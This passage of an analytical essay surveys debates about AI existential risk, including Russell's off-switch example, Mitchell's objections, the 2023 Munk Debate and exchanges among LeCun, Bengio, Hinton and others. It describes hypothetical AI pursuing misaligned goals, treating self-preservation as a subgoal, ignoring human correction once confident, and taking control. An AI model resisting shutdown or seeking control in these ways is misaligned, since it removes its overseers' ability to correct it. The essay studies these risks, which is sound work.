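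Such a robot also has a reason to let people stop it, because doing so can serve its own objective. Suppose a household robot is considering felling an old tree that shades the vegetable bed. Felling the tree is worth 10 to an owner who doesn't care about it and −30 to an owner who loves it, while leaving it alone is worth 0. If the robot is 80 per cent confident that the owner doesn't care, felling the tree at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. If the robot announces its plan and lets the owner switch it off, an owner who loves the tree will do so and lose nothing, and the expected value rises to 0.8 × 10 = 8.

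The last column of the table allows for owners who sometimes make mistakes, either stopping a robot they should have let proceed or letting one proceed that they should have stopped. The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them.

| Robot's confidence that the owner doesn't care about the tree | Value of felling at once | Value of letting a faultless owner decide | Owner's error rate above which the robot does better to ignore the owner |
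|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 8 | 43% |
| 95% | 8 | 9.5 | 14% |
| 99% | 9.6 | 9.9 | 3% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

The robot defers because it is uncertain, so it has less reason to defer as it becomes more certain. That is fine if it has become confident by learning the truth, but a robot that is confident and wrong will cut down a tree its owner loves. Russell claims only that an uncertain robot has a "nonnegative" incentive to let people switch it off, and that incentive could be zero. He also says the proof that such a robot benefits people depends on assumptions about its starting probabilities. If it starts out certain that nobody loves trees, it will not count the owner's pleas as evidence.

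Russell acknowledges other difficulties. People don't always act on their preferences, so a machine that took a chess player's every move as deliberate might conclude that the loser wanted to lose. Preferences also change, and a machine might gradually mold them into ones that are easier to satisfy.

Mitchell set out her own doubts in 2022 in Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*. Researchers had taught robots to do backflips using a related method, in which a machine infers goals from human behavior or feedback. Mitchell thinks values are much harder to learn this way. People want an assistant to be truthful, for example, but they also want it to protect someone's privacy or avoid an insult, and nobody can list all the exceptions.

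Russell's robot does roughly what Mitchell expects of any intelligent machine, since it considers what a person wants and not only the words of the request. Russell and Mitchell disagree about where this behavior comes from. He thinks engineers must design it in, while she thinks a machine without it would not be intelligent.

### Knowing and caring

The standard reply to Mitchell is that knowing what people want is different from being motivated to provide it. Russell had made this reply in 2019 to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who said that any program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of its goals would understand the problems it was causing people. Russell answered that the machine may well be aware of the problems but they are "none of its concern", much as the coffee robot gives no weight to the human's objection. He added that making a self-driving car a better driver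 won't cause it to refuse addresses divisible by 17.

This answers Brooks well, but Mitchell doubts that a general intelligence would keep its goal in a separate place, as a car or a chess program does. A human case is a fairer test because nobody entered the goal.

A person can understand a request without trying to fulfil it. A man who sells worthless bonds to pensioners has to know that they want a safe income and something to leave their grandchildren, or his brochure wouldn't fool anyone. When one of them asks him to look after her savings, he understands her as well as an honest adviser would, but he steals the money. He doesn't lack common sense, and his understanding of people helps him steal.

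His example shows that intelligence doesn't guarantee goodwill, but proponents also need to show that intelligence can be combined with any goal, such as making as many paper clips as possible. He wants money and comfort, as most people do, and he wouldn't wipe out humanity to sell another bond, because he has to live in the same world. Mitchell could say that he is what her theory predicts, an intelligence whose goals, including the bad ones, came out of a human life.

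He also never meant to do what the pensioner asked, whereas Russell's climate machine is carrying out its orders. A closer parallel is a call-centre worker whose pay depends on how many calls she finishes. She knows the target exists so that customers get help, but she hangs up on the difficult ones anyway. Still, she wouldn't poison them to stop them calling. Mitchell wrote in 2019 that common sense, values and social judgment would temper a machine's pursuit of its objectives, as they do this worker's. Proponents doubt that a machine would have the concerns that restrain her.

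Some philosophers would reject the distinction. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, point out that Socrates thought nobody does wrong knowingly, and that some modern philosophers hold that moral reasons motivate any rational agent who is aware of them. On that view, the bond seller has failed to understand something. The position is respectable, but it would be risky to rely on when building a powerful machine, because many people appear to know that fraud is wrong and commit it anyway.

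Mitchell's intuition is common. In a pilot study of 331 British participants, Myers and Everett told some that AI would probably surpass human intelligence and the others that it would not match it in the near future. The first group expected AI to be more moral, rating it 3.20 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.57 in the second group. They also expected it to be more dangerous, so they evidently didn't think a more moral machine would be a safe one.

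### What remains when both definitions are granted

In the essay, the listener concludes that Russell and Mitchell didn't really disagree about powerful machines but used "intelligence" to mean different things. In the listener's view, Russell meant the capacity to influence the future flexibly in pursuit of many different goals, and Mitchell meant something closer to friendliness. This explains well why the podcast was frustrating, but it is unfair to Mitchell. She argues in her writing that the abilities Russell fears can't develop without much of the rest of a humanlike mind, which is a factual claim and not a definition of intelligence as friendliness.

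The climate machine is intelligent under Russell's definition but not under Mitchell's. Whichever definition is used, both can still ask whether a machine could become capable enough to overpower humanity without acquiring the concerns that restrain most people. The first and third steps of Mitchell's argument are largely about the word "intelligent", but this question would remain if everyone stopped using it.

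Mitchell came close to naming this crux in her 2022 Quanta Magazine column. She wrote that Russell's conclusion follows if intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, if people can insert any goal into a superintelligent machine, and if the machine will do anything to achieve it. After this fair summary, she attacked the idea of inserting goals. She thinks a generally intelligent system would have to develop its goals through its own social and cultural upbringing. This answers the standard reply because it denies that a fully formed intelligence could know everything about people and still have no goals until somebody supplied them.

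But Mitchell's evidence comes from human beings, and the fact that knowledge and motives develop together in people doesn't show that they must do so in machines. Her conclusion is also less comforting than she makes it sound. If engineers can't insert goals, they also can't insert Russell's uncertainty about goals or a willingness to accept correction. They would have to hope that the machine's upbringing gave it good motives, and the example of the bond seller shows that an upbringing doesn't guarantee this.

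Mitchell also argues that a thinking machine might not be so formidable. She borrows the argument from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who asked in 1979 whether a thinking computer could add fast and answered "perhaps not". People can't directly use their own neurons to add up a grocery bill, and a thinking computer might have no better access to its own circuits. But people use calculators, and a thinking computer could run one too.

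She could more easily defend the weaker claim that machines learning from human culture will probably pick up enough ordinary human concern to avoid monstrous plans, even though intelligence alone doesn't guarantee it. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, gave this some support. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* describes a dispute over whether Yudkowsky and his colleagues should now consider alignment easier than they had thought, since GPT-4 seemed to follow directions and stay within moral limits fairly well. Some proponents replied that they had never doubted that a machine would understand human values, only that it would care about them. That reply is a little too quick, because following an instruction as the speaker intended takes more than understanding, and the bond seller understood but never did it.

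The same evidence casts doubt on Mitchell's stronger claim. Myers and Everett note that more capable models tend to agree more with human moral intuitions, but they attribute this largely to deliberate and expensive safety training, and say that highly capable models without such training don't show the same agreement. If they are right, intelligence alone doesn't make a machine care about people. Engineers have to build that concern in, as Russell said, and to some extent they can.

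## The Munk Debate of June 2023

On 22 June 2023, Mitchell again argued that AI is not an existential threat, this time alongside LeCun and against Tegmark and Bengio. The motion was "Be it resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat." The organizers of the 2021 podcast held the debate at Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto, and it sold out, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*.

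Each speaker gave an opening statement and a three-minute rebuttal. Rudyard Griffiths, the moderator, then led a discussion, and all four made closing statements. Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence* is a machine-generated summary of the debate recording. The Hub (2023) published interviews that Griffiths had recorded with each speaker beforehand, in which the arguments are often clearer.

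### Tegmark and Bengio for the motion

Tegmark began by arguing that as technology grows more powerful, from rocks to bombs to nuclear and biological weapons, a single mistake or crime can do more damage. Engineers usually make a technology safe by fixing it after things go wrong. Tegmark thought this works for weaker technologies but not for superhuman AI, because the first serious accident could leave no chance to learn from it.

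He described three ways in which AI could wipe people out. A system might relentlessly pursue a goal that doesn't match human goals, much as people drive species extinct when they cut down a rainforest for money. Someone who wants to kill as many people as possible might tell an obedient system to do it. Or people might be outcompeted. Companies with AI chief executives and armies with AI generals would beat those without them, so each would voluntarily give up control because its rivals had done so.

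The competition argument does not require an AI that disobeys or a person who wants to kill. The skeptics answered that AI might not improve a company's performance much, and that people had adapted to writing and calculators without losing their agency. Tegmark replied that when machines became stronger than people, workers moved from physical to mental work, but superhuman AI would leave them no other kind of work to move to. This is a good reply to the calculator comparison, though he moved quickly from people being economically useless to people being extinct. Most pensioners do no paid work, yet they live safely in countries where they can vote. The outcome depends on whether people would keep that kind of power after handing so many decisions to machines.

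Bengio was less certain than Tegmark. He told Griffiths that GPT-4 wasn't dangerous by itself and that it lacked the deliberate reasoning people use to check a first thought. He thought researchers might add this in a few years or in several decades, but he saw no scientific reason why they would fail, since the brain is a machine too. Digital machines would also have the advantage of sharing what they learn. Even a 20-year wait would worry him, because governments had spent decades doing little about climate change.

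His main fear was that many people would have access to powerful AI. He thought somebody would almost certainly misuse it, from malice or misunderstanding. If a billion people had access and only one in a million wanted to do terrible harm, there would be a thousand such people. He also repeated the argument from the 2019 thread that self-preservation is a useful subgoal for almost any goal. He said he had changed his mind about superhuman AI only in the previous few months, because of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

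### LeCun and Mitchell against it

LeCun called AI safety "just another engineering problem". He argued that nobody could have made a turbojet safe in 1930, because nobody had built one, and that nobody had yet invented the design that would lead to human-level AI. He expected engineers to start with something about as clever as a mouse and check that it behaved well before making it cleverer. They would control it through his objective-driven design, which he and Bengio were still arguing about in 2026. He told Griffiths that if they couldn't make it safe, "we're just not going to build it."

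He cited as a precedent the nuclear-powered cars and rockets that people seriously considered in the 1950s and then abandoned as too dangerous. The example supports him less than he thought, because few people would have wanted a car that endangered its own driver. Governments still built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads, because they wanted a weapon that would endanger others.

LeCun responded to Bengio's fear of misuse by arguing that good people are more numerous and better funded, so they will have the more powerful AI. He pointed out that social networks already use AI to remove hate speech and terrorist propaganda. But a filter that catches 99 per cent of hateful posts is a success, whereas a defence that stops 99 per cent of a thousand attempts to release a deadly virus lets ten through. Superior resources help with both problems, but they don't guarantee the near-perfect record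 needed to prevent such attacks.

Mitchell argued that there was nothing yet to defend against, because current systems are tools without desires or agency. As an example of hype, she told Griffiths about a report in *The New York Times* that GPT-4 had hired a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block bots, and had lied to the worker. She had looked into the story and found that GPT-4 couldn't access the web. A person had suggested using a hired worker and had done all the typing. This was a useful correction, but it concerned what one system could do in early 2023, while the motion was about where research is heading.

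On stage, Mitchell repeated her 2021 argument that a machine cleverer than people would have the common sense to understand their requests. She thought that terrorists could already find instructions for weapons online, and that society's many institutions would make it hard for anyone to kill everybody. She added that researchers in the 1950s and 1960s had predicted superintelligent machines and been wrong. Tegmark replied that most researchers had recently made the opposite mistake, expecting machines to need decades to master language. Both examples are good reasons to distrust confident forecasts, including Mitchell's that such machines are far away.

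Although LeCun and Mitchell reached the same conclusion, they contradicted each other on the way.

| Question | LeCun | Mitchell |
|---|---|---|
| When will machines match people? | Gradually, once researchers find the missing components. Bengio counted him among those who thought it could take only a few years. | Not in the foreseeable future |
| Why will people be safe? | Engineers will give machines safe objectives and no wish to dominate. | Current systems have no goals of their own, and a truly intelligent one would understand what people want. |
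| Would chatbots be dangerous if they reached human level? | Yes, they are "intrinsically unsafe", but they won't get there. | They won't get there, and a system that did would need common sense. |

Tegmark made fun of his opponents' positions by comparing humanity to people on a ship who have heard there may be a waterfall ahead. In his analogy, Mitchell doubted that the waterfall existed, and LeCun said the crew would work out what to do when they got closer.

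Two different reasons for a conclusion can still support it better than one. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that Mitchell is right that dangerous machines are too far off to matter, and a 90 per cent chance that LeCun is right that engineers will control them if they come sooner. The chance that both are wrong is 0.4 × 0.1, or 4 per cent. That is lower than the listener's doubt about either argument alone, but a 4 per cent chance of losing control of such machines is not negligible. To reduce it to one in 10,000, the listener would have to be 99.975 per cent sure that LeCun is right about the engineers. LeCun's own view of the timing also makes the 60 per cent for Mitchell harder to justify.

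Before the debate, Griffiths asked LeCun what he would need to see to become concerned. LeCun talked about why Hinton had changed his mind and why intelligent machines wouldn't necessarily want to dominate, but he never said what he would need to see. Griffiths also asked all four speakers which opposing argument they found most credible. Mitchell chose misuse by bad actors, though she doubted that AI would make it an existential danger. LeCun said he wasn't worried because he had thought a lot about how to design AI for safety and had a solution, though nobody had built it yet. Tegmark and Bengio talked about their hopes for regulation and research without choosing an argument. With these questions, Griffiths came closer than anyone did on stage to finding out what would change the speakers' minds, but unfortunately nobody pressed the speakers further.

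LeCun made one testable prediction. He bet that the kind of language model behind ChatGPT, which produces text one piece at a time, would disappear within five years (by June 2028) because something more controllable would replace it.

### The vote

Before the speeches, 67 per cent of the audience voted for the motion and 33 per cent against, and 92 per cent said they might change their minds. At the end, the voting system failed. Griffiths asked for a show of hands, called the result a draw for the time being, and promised to email everyone a ballot.

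Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) reports that LeCun and Mitchell won with a 3-point swing against the motion, which implies a final vote of about 64 per cent in favour. Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* reports a 4-point gain for the skeptics, and an early forum account put the final vote at 61 per cent in favour. By all three accounts, a large majority still supported the motion, but its proponents lost because the organizers award victory to the side that gains votes.

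These figures are weak evidence of which side argued better. If 10 per cent of each side switched for reasons unrelated to the arguments, the motion would lose 6.7 points and gain 3.3, and its share would fall from 67 to 63.6 per cent. A switch of about 9 per cent on each side produces the official swing, and one of about 18 per cent produces the 61 per cent in the forum account. The larger side has more people to lose, so random switching at equal rates helps the side that starts behind.

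The email ballot adds another problem, because the people who reply may differ from the audience as a whole. Support could appear to fall even if nobody changed their mind, provided the skeptics' supporters were slightly keener to vote. For example, if an audience of 1,000 has 670 supporters of the motion and 330 opponents, and half of the supporters and 57 per cent of the opponents return the ballot, the count is 335 to 188, and support appears to have fallen from 67 to 64 per cent.

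A notice from Munk Debates says that only 3 percent of the audience changed their opinions. The 3-point swing to the skeptics doesn't show this, because people who switch in opposite directions cancel out. The same swing would result if 3 percent of the audience moved to the skeptics and nobody moved the other way, or if 9 percent of each side switched.

### Byrnes on how the speakers missed each other

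Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, wrote the most useful analysis of the debate, *Munk AI debate confusions and possible cruxes*. He is a risk proponent and says so, but he criticizes both sides. He found five ways in which the speakers talked past each other:

1. They disagreed about whether to count the work that people will do to prevent a disaster. LeCun saw no existential threat because engineers would make AI safe. Bengio replied that someone who proposes solutions must believe there is a problem. In Byrnes's comparison, an ordinary resident can say that fires rarely spread through the city, but the fire chief knows how much work goes into stopping them.
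2. They argued about dates and chatbots, although the motion mentioned neither. Tegmark asked his opponents how likely machines were to take over most human tasks within 20 years, and Mitchell brought up the failed predictions of the 1950s. If astronomers found a meteor due to hit Earth in 2123, Byrnes writes, everyone would accept that it was an existential threat.
3. They used comparisons that created a mood as well as making a point. Tegmark said that a more intelligent Hitler would have been worse, and Mitchell likened fear of AI to unfounded fears about vaccines.
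4. They slipped from whether the danger exists to what governments should do about it. LeCun used part of his opening statement to plead for open-source AI, and Tegmark wanted companies to prove that their systems were safe, as drug makers must. A person can believe in the danger and oppose a particular law, as Byrnes did when he weakly opposed a ban on large training runs.
5. They changed the subject to which problems deserve attention. Mitchell said in her opening and closing statements that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harms AI already causes.

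The confusion over prevention, which Byrnes considered minor, may have mattered more than he thought. LeCun and Bengio could have agreed on every fact about how dangerous an AI system would be without safeguards and still voted differently on the motion. Their real disagreement was over whether the ordinary care of engineers would be enough or whether safety also needed new laws and a large research effort, and the motion didn't cover that question.

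The motion also set no minimum size for the risk. *Munk Debate on AI*, a short commentary by someone sympathetic to LeCun's approach, notes that Tegmark said he was only arguing that the risk was "not zero percent", while LeCun called it "negligible". A risk of one in 10,000 fits both descriptions. The commentary suggests that the speakers should have debated whether to slow down AI research or whether to release the most advanced models as open source. Either motion would have required them to say how large they thought the risk was and what they would give up to reduce it.

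Byrnes then proposed cruxes, and he thought the main one for LeCun was whether LeCun's design would produce an obedient machine. Byrnes expects it to produce one that pursues its own interests without regard for people. If he is right, LeCun's answer about bad actors also fails, because good people would have no trustworthy AI to stop them with. This is a good crux because a convincing demonstration either way should change both men's views.

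He listed four claims that he would try to persuade Mitchell of. The first was that nobody should be 99 per cent sure that a particular advance in AI is more than 30 years away. The second was that 30 years is still the foreseeable future, because people save for retirement and plan cities over longer periods. The third, which was the standard reply to her argument in 2021, was that a machine can know what is right without caring about it. The fourth was that a danger can be real before anyone has a tested mathematical model of it. If astronomers saw a fleet of alien ships approaching, nobody could calculate the chance of extinction, but calling it negligible would be foolish.

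The claims about the 30 years are strong and address Mitchell's central argument. The alien fleet is less convincing, because everyone in the story can see the ships, while Mitchell's complaint was that proponents only imagine superintelligence. Bengio had a better answer on stage. He granted that nobody has evidence of a teapot flying between Jupiter and Saturn, but said that there is plenty of evidence that machines are becoming more capable. That evidence doesn't show how capable they will become, so skeptics still question each step of the argument separately. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) examines Kokotajlo and Yudkowsky's claims about the intelligence explosion, superintelligence and lethal misalignment in turn.

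Byrnes's list for Mitchell is also rather one-sided. It has four things she should come to believe, but nothing she could show him that would make him less worried.

### What people who doubt the risk made of it

The economist Joshua Gans was in the audience and opposed the motion before and after the debate. He writes in *Why I am not worried about Superintelligent machines killing us all* that none of the four debaters convinced him because their arguments were too superficial. He thought that Bengio and Mitchell agreed more than they realized, and that their remaining differences were a matter of pessimism and optimism, with no solid evidence to settle them. LeCun, who was on Gans's side, made him "very nervous" about trusting scientists to solve the problems, though Gans was thinking of dangers nearer than superintelligence.

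He then gave three arguments that he wished somebody had made on stage. They all assume that a superintelligent machine does appear:

- It would have little reason to fight people. They would hardly threaten it unless it attacked them, most resources are elsewhere in the universe, and a patient machine that didn't yet know what it needed from Earth would avoid wrecking the place.
- It would face its own alignment problem. A machine that wants to build a cleverer successor has to worry that the successor will compete with it, so it might stop improving itself or proceed slowly, and people would have time to react.
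- If such machines destroyed their makers and spread through space, some should have reached Earth by now from other civilizations, and none has.

The argument about successors is the best of these because it uses the proponents' own reasoning against a sudden takeover. But it gives more reason to expect delay than safety, since a machine might solve the problem, or might take the risk if it feared being overtaken by a rival, as Tegmark said companies and armies do. Gans's point about fighting answers the idea of a war, but Tegmark's rainforest example doesn't involve one, since loggers don't bother to fight beetles. The absence of alien machines is weak evidence, because people would also see none if advanced civilizations were extremely rare, whatever those civilizations did with AI. Gans calls all of this speculation and accepts that a superintelligence might control people in ways they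 never noticed, which many proponents would count as an existential catastrophe.

Commentators sympathetic to LeCun complained instead that his debate partner doubted advanced AI was coming at all. They saw nothing reckless in his plan to make AI safe by testing and improving it at each stage. A second speaker who thought AGI was possible and easy to make safe could have explained why, and the proponents would have had to answer the stronger version of LeCun's case.

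In the replies to Byrnes's article, one reader complained that Bengio and Tegmark never explained step by step how AI would cause extinction. Byrnes answered that a debate is a bad place for such details. He would argue that companies are heading towards billions of AI systems that can do everything people can, that nobody knows how to tell whether these systems mean well, and that extinction should therefore at least be considered possible. A skeptical reader called this the most convincing form of the argument, but doubted that anyone could reach billions of such systems without first making AI safe enough not to end humanity. The same reader thought the argument worked well for smaller catastrophes, and that the public wouldn't care much whether AI killed everyone or 1 per cent of humanity. The debaters had spent some of their time on that distinction because the motion required it.

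### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Mitchell thought that exaggerating the existential threat was itself harmful. In her closing statement, she criticized Hinton for playing down misinformation and bias in favour of the idea that AI will take over. She wanted people to deal with risks for which there was evidence. A 2023 *Nature* editorial made the same argument. According to *Big bang, low bar*, it urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

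Byrnes objected that the distraction argument assumes the motion is false. A town that builds a flood barrier has less money for mending roads, and whether that is a mistake depends on how likely the flood is. If AI has a one in ten chance of killing everyone, people are right to pay attention to it even if other problems get less attention. The objection is correct but a little unfair to Mitchell, who had given separate reasons for thinking the risk negligible. If those reasons are good, the distraction does real harm, but that harm isn't evidence that the reasons are good.

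She also made a testable causal claim. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants. According to DIZH, a digital research initiative of Zurich's universities, the participants came from the United States and the United Kingdom. They saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasized its benefits. The researchers then compared how worried the groups were about different risks.

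Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe, but their concern about bias, misinformation and lost jobs stayed high. This is evidence against the claim that fear of extinction crowds out other worries, since that concern would then have fallen. Participants were also much more worried about immediate risks than existential ones. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes concludes that discussion of long-term risks doesn't automatically reduce people's alertness to present problems.

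Some proponents have claimed more than this. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats the study as proof that the claim about distraction "simply is not true". But a participant can worry about two things at once, while parliamentary committees have limited time for hearings and foundations have limited money for grants. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction, saying that Hoes and Gilardi's results weigh against a simple version of the claim about individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

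Even if an institution has neglected present harms, it is hard to show that talk of extinction was the cause. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the argument that such talk distracts from present harms into premises and questions each one. Some critics say, for example, that warnings of extinction increase hype and investment, which then draw attention away from current problems. The paper offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT both caused the investment and made more people worry about extinction. It accepts that technology executives who resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves could well distract from current harms. But it questions whether talk of existential risk made these executives prominent, and it notes that companies are very concerned about immediate harms that could damage their brands.

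One reader of Byrnes's article wished that somebody had asked Mitchell which policies against extinction would get in the way of work on present harms. The answer depends on the policy. A law that made companies test their models before release could cover both racial bias and whether the models help people make biological weapons. Moving research money from bias to superintelligence would be the trade-off she feared. A long pause in AI development would mean losing benefits in science, health care and education, a loss she mentioned on stage, even if bias still got as much attention.

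## Written exchanges of 2023 and 2024: Bengio, Hinton, LeCun, Ng and Yudkowsky

In April 2023, two months before he spoke in Toronto, LeCun argued with Yudkowsky on Twitter. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz preserved the exchange in *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation* (2023) and called LeCun's side obvious nonsense. LeCun compared superhuman machines to large companies, which can do far more than any one person. People control companies through corporate law, and he expected them to manage the machines in much the same way.

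Yudkowsky answered that a crowd of people doesn't make a superintelligence. He pointed out that Garry Kasparov once beat a huge team of chess players led by four grandmasters, and he doubted that all of Meta's employees together were more brilliant in every respect than the mathematician John von Neumann. A reader of the transcript objected that chess allows only one move at a time, whereas thousands of people can build cars at once. Another reader replied that finding legal loopholes is more like chess, because adding people doesn't let a company do better than its best person. That seems right, and it weakens LeCun's comparison, since the ability to evade rules is what would make a machine hard to govern. Corporate law hasn't always controlled companies either, as when the East India Company raised armies and took over a large share of the world's population.

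LeCun also wrote that, at worst, engineers would find no good way to make such machines safe and so wouldn't deploy them. One reader pointed out that this depends on how much warning people get and how reliably companies like Meta would stop. If ten companies can build a dangerous system and each is 95 per cent likely to hold back, the chance that all ten do so is about 60 per cent. Researchers can study how much warning people would get, so that question would have made a good crux, but neither man proposed it.

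LeCun and Yudkowsky traded insults. LeCun accused Yudkowsky of scaring teenagers, and Yudkowsky replied that LeCun's employer had contributed to many cases of teenage depression. LeCun told Yudkowsky, who has no doctorate, that doing one and getting papers past reviewers teaches scientists not to delude themselves. In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023), a safety advocate blamed LeCun's opponents for much of the decline in the quality of the discussion around him.

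LeCun also gave an outdated account of his friends' views when he told the computer scientist Scott Aaronson on Facebook that neither Bengio nor Hinton thought there was any significant probability of AI killing everyone. Aaronson pointed out that Bengio had signed the letter asking for a six-month pause, and that Hinton had called such an outcome "not inconceivable".

### Hinton and Ng on whether language models understand

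Ng and LeCun argued against the pause in a short recorded conversation, transcribed as *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*. In June 2023, Ng recorded a friendlier conversation with Hinton. According to Analytics India Magazine, they agreed that AI researchers need to reach a consensus on the risks, as climate scientists did on global warming. They thought the first technical question to settle was whether language models understand the world, and both believed that the models do.

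Hinton traced his disagreement with LeCun to the same question. Marginal Revolution's *What does Geoffrey Hinton believe about AGI existential risk?* (2023) quotes an interview in which a journalist asked him for the strongest argument against his own position. Hinton replied that LeCun thought the position was rubbish, and that it all depended on whether ChatGPT understands what it is saying. LeCun held that understanding the world requires acting on it. Hinton joked that this was tough on astrophysicists, who can't act on black holes. The example is weakened by the fact that astrophysicists have acted on other physical objects all their lives.

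Ng later cited an experiment with the board game Othello. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network only on lists of moves, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. They found a representation of the board inside the network, and when they altered it, the network chose moves that suited the altered board. This result is hard to explain if the network only recombines sequences it has seen.

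Hinton had said that people make things up too, and that neural networks store numerical weights and no text. The psychologist Gary Marcus disputed this in *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton’s weakest argument*. ChatGPT had claimed that Marcus owned a pet chicken called Henrietta, and he suspected that it had confused him with Gary Oswalt, who illustrated a book called *Henrietta Gets a Nest*. Marcus answered that people rarely make up things like this, and that networks can reproduce long stretches of newspaper articles from their weights almost word for word. He and Hinton could both be right about different cases, since a network can infer the state of a game board and still get basic facts about a person wrong.

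The question was also a poor way to settle the argument about risk. In *Hinton vs LeCun vs Ng vs Tegmark vs O*, Marcus sided with LeCun on understanding but wanted strong regulation, and said that LeCun had no plausible argument on AI risk, only a hope. With Marcus included, every combination of views on understanding and risk had a defender.

| | Do language models understand what they write? | Do the dangers call for rules on AI development itself? |
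|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Yes | Yes |
| Ng | Yes, to some extent | No |
| LeCun | Only superficially | No |
| Marcus | Only superficially | Yes |

Hinton and Ng would therefore still have disagreed about the risk even if they had agreed about whether AI models understand the world. Understanding affects the risk only indirectly, because a system that understands the world better can probably do more in it. Hinton's argument also requires that such a system would seek control. When the New Statesman suggested that he was attributing motives to the models, he agreed that nobody knows what motives they have, if any, but he thought they would seek control to achieve the goals people set them.

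### What changed Bengio's mind

In 2019 Bengio mostly summarized other people's arguments, though he already worried that a clever enough machine might foil attempts to set its objective. Afterwards, he mainly changed his view of how soon this would matter. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (July 2024), he recalled that he and most other AI researchers had thought abilities like ChatGPT's were decades away.

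Bengio signed the pause letter in spring 2023 and wrote that even the leading experts could not rule out catastrophic use of such AI systems. He then wrote a dialogue, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, between someone who worries and someone who thinks there is no need to. That autumn he said in a newspaper article that his apprehension had grown steadily as the models improved. VentureBeat reported that the risks kept him up at night, especially when he thought about his grandson.

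Bengio changed his mind because of new software, not because Russell or Yudkowsky had persuaded him. This was a reasonable basis for revising his view of timing, since someone who was wrong by decades about when machines would master language should be less sure that the next advance is far off. But the early arrival of that ability gives no reason to think that capable machines would turn against people, and for that part of his case Bengio still relies on the arguments he had summarized in 2019.

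### Bengio and LeCun on Facebook

In an October 2023 Facebook post, LeCun urged the "silent majority" of AI scientists who believe AI is reliable to speak up. VentureBeat reported that the post drew more than 150 comments. Bengio replied that nobody yet understood how to design powerful AI systems that are safe, and that the problem needed major investment. LeCun said that a lot of money was already going into making AI safe and reliable. That same month, Bengio and Hinton joined 22 other experts in asking companies and governments to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety, which was far more than anyone was spending.

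They then argued about open release, the practice of publishing a model's weights so that anyone can run and modify it. Bengio compared this to handing out dangerous weapons. LeCun rejected the comparison, arguing that people design AI to enhance human intelligence, not to do harm. Jason Eisner, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University and Microsoft, supported Bengio. Bengio added that limiting access to powerful systems would reduce the danger even if it couldn't remove it.

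LeCun's reply concerns what AI is for, whereas Bengio was worried about what people could do with it. Factories make ammonium nitrate for farmers, but bombers have used it too. Governments haven't banned the fertilizer, but many control who can buy it. Nobody would give up fertilizer to prevent every bomb, which supports LeCun's argument. But the comparison also weakens it, because a government can tighten the rules on next year's fertilizer, while a company can't take back a model that people have already copied.

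A few weeks later, in Business Insider's *The 'stakes are too high' to ignore extinction risks of AI* (2023), Bengio said that LeCun "doesn't know — nobody knows" whether AI will be a problem. He also said that they agreed human-level AI could take anything from a few years to a few decades. Their dispute was therefore about who bears the burden of proof when the outcome is uncertain. Bengio wanted strong evidence that a catastrophe can't happen, while LeCun thought the people predicting one should show how a real design would cause it.

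### Who gains from talk of extinction

The argument moved to X, formerly Twitter, at the end of October. Tegmark said he would love to hear LeCun make "arguments rather than acronyms". LeCun answered that Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind were lobbying for regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to suit itself. According to DailyAI, he told Tegmark that Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were giving the lobbyists ammunition. LeCun feared that a few companies would end up controlling AI. According to Futurism, he also said that AI was not a natural phenomenon beyond human control, because particular people build it and can choose to build the right things.

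Ng told *The Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies were creating fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open models. Hinton replied that his leaving Google to speak freely was a data point against this theory. He later added, in Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)*, that he was 75 and had decided to retire then anyway. This slightly weakens his departure as evidence against Ng's theory, but doesn't suggest that he was speaking for corporate interests.

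LeCun's version of the charge was more careful than Ng's. He thought some of the company heads were sincerely worried but wrong, and that a sense of superiority led them to trust only themselves with AI. He told Hinton that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently" helping companies that wanted to keep the technology to themselves. Economists call such alliances "bootleggers and Baptists", after the Baptists who made the moral argument for bans on Sunday alcohol sales in the United States and the bootleggers who supported the bans because they profited from them.

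There is some evidence that Google had a commercial motive to support regulation. According to a memo that leaked from the company in 2023, open-source developers were doing with $100 what Google struggled to do with $10 million. Hassabis denied seeking regulatory capture. LeCun's employer, Meta, also had a commercial interest, since free models make it harder for rivals to charge for theirs. If a company would profit from a proposed law, that is a good reason to read the law carefully, but the warnings used to support it could still be right.

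Hinton also challenged LeCun's claim that good people would have the more powerful AI. He compared it to arguing that nuclear weapons should be released as open source because the good guys would always have bigger ones. LeCun did not address the comparison in his reply. He said he had nothing against regulating products but opposed rules on research and development, particularly arbitrary limits on computing power.

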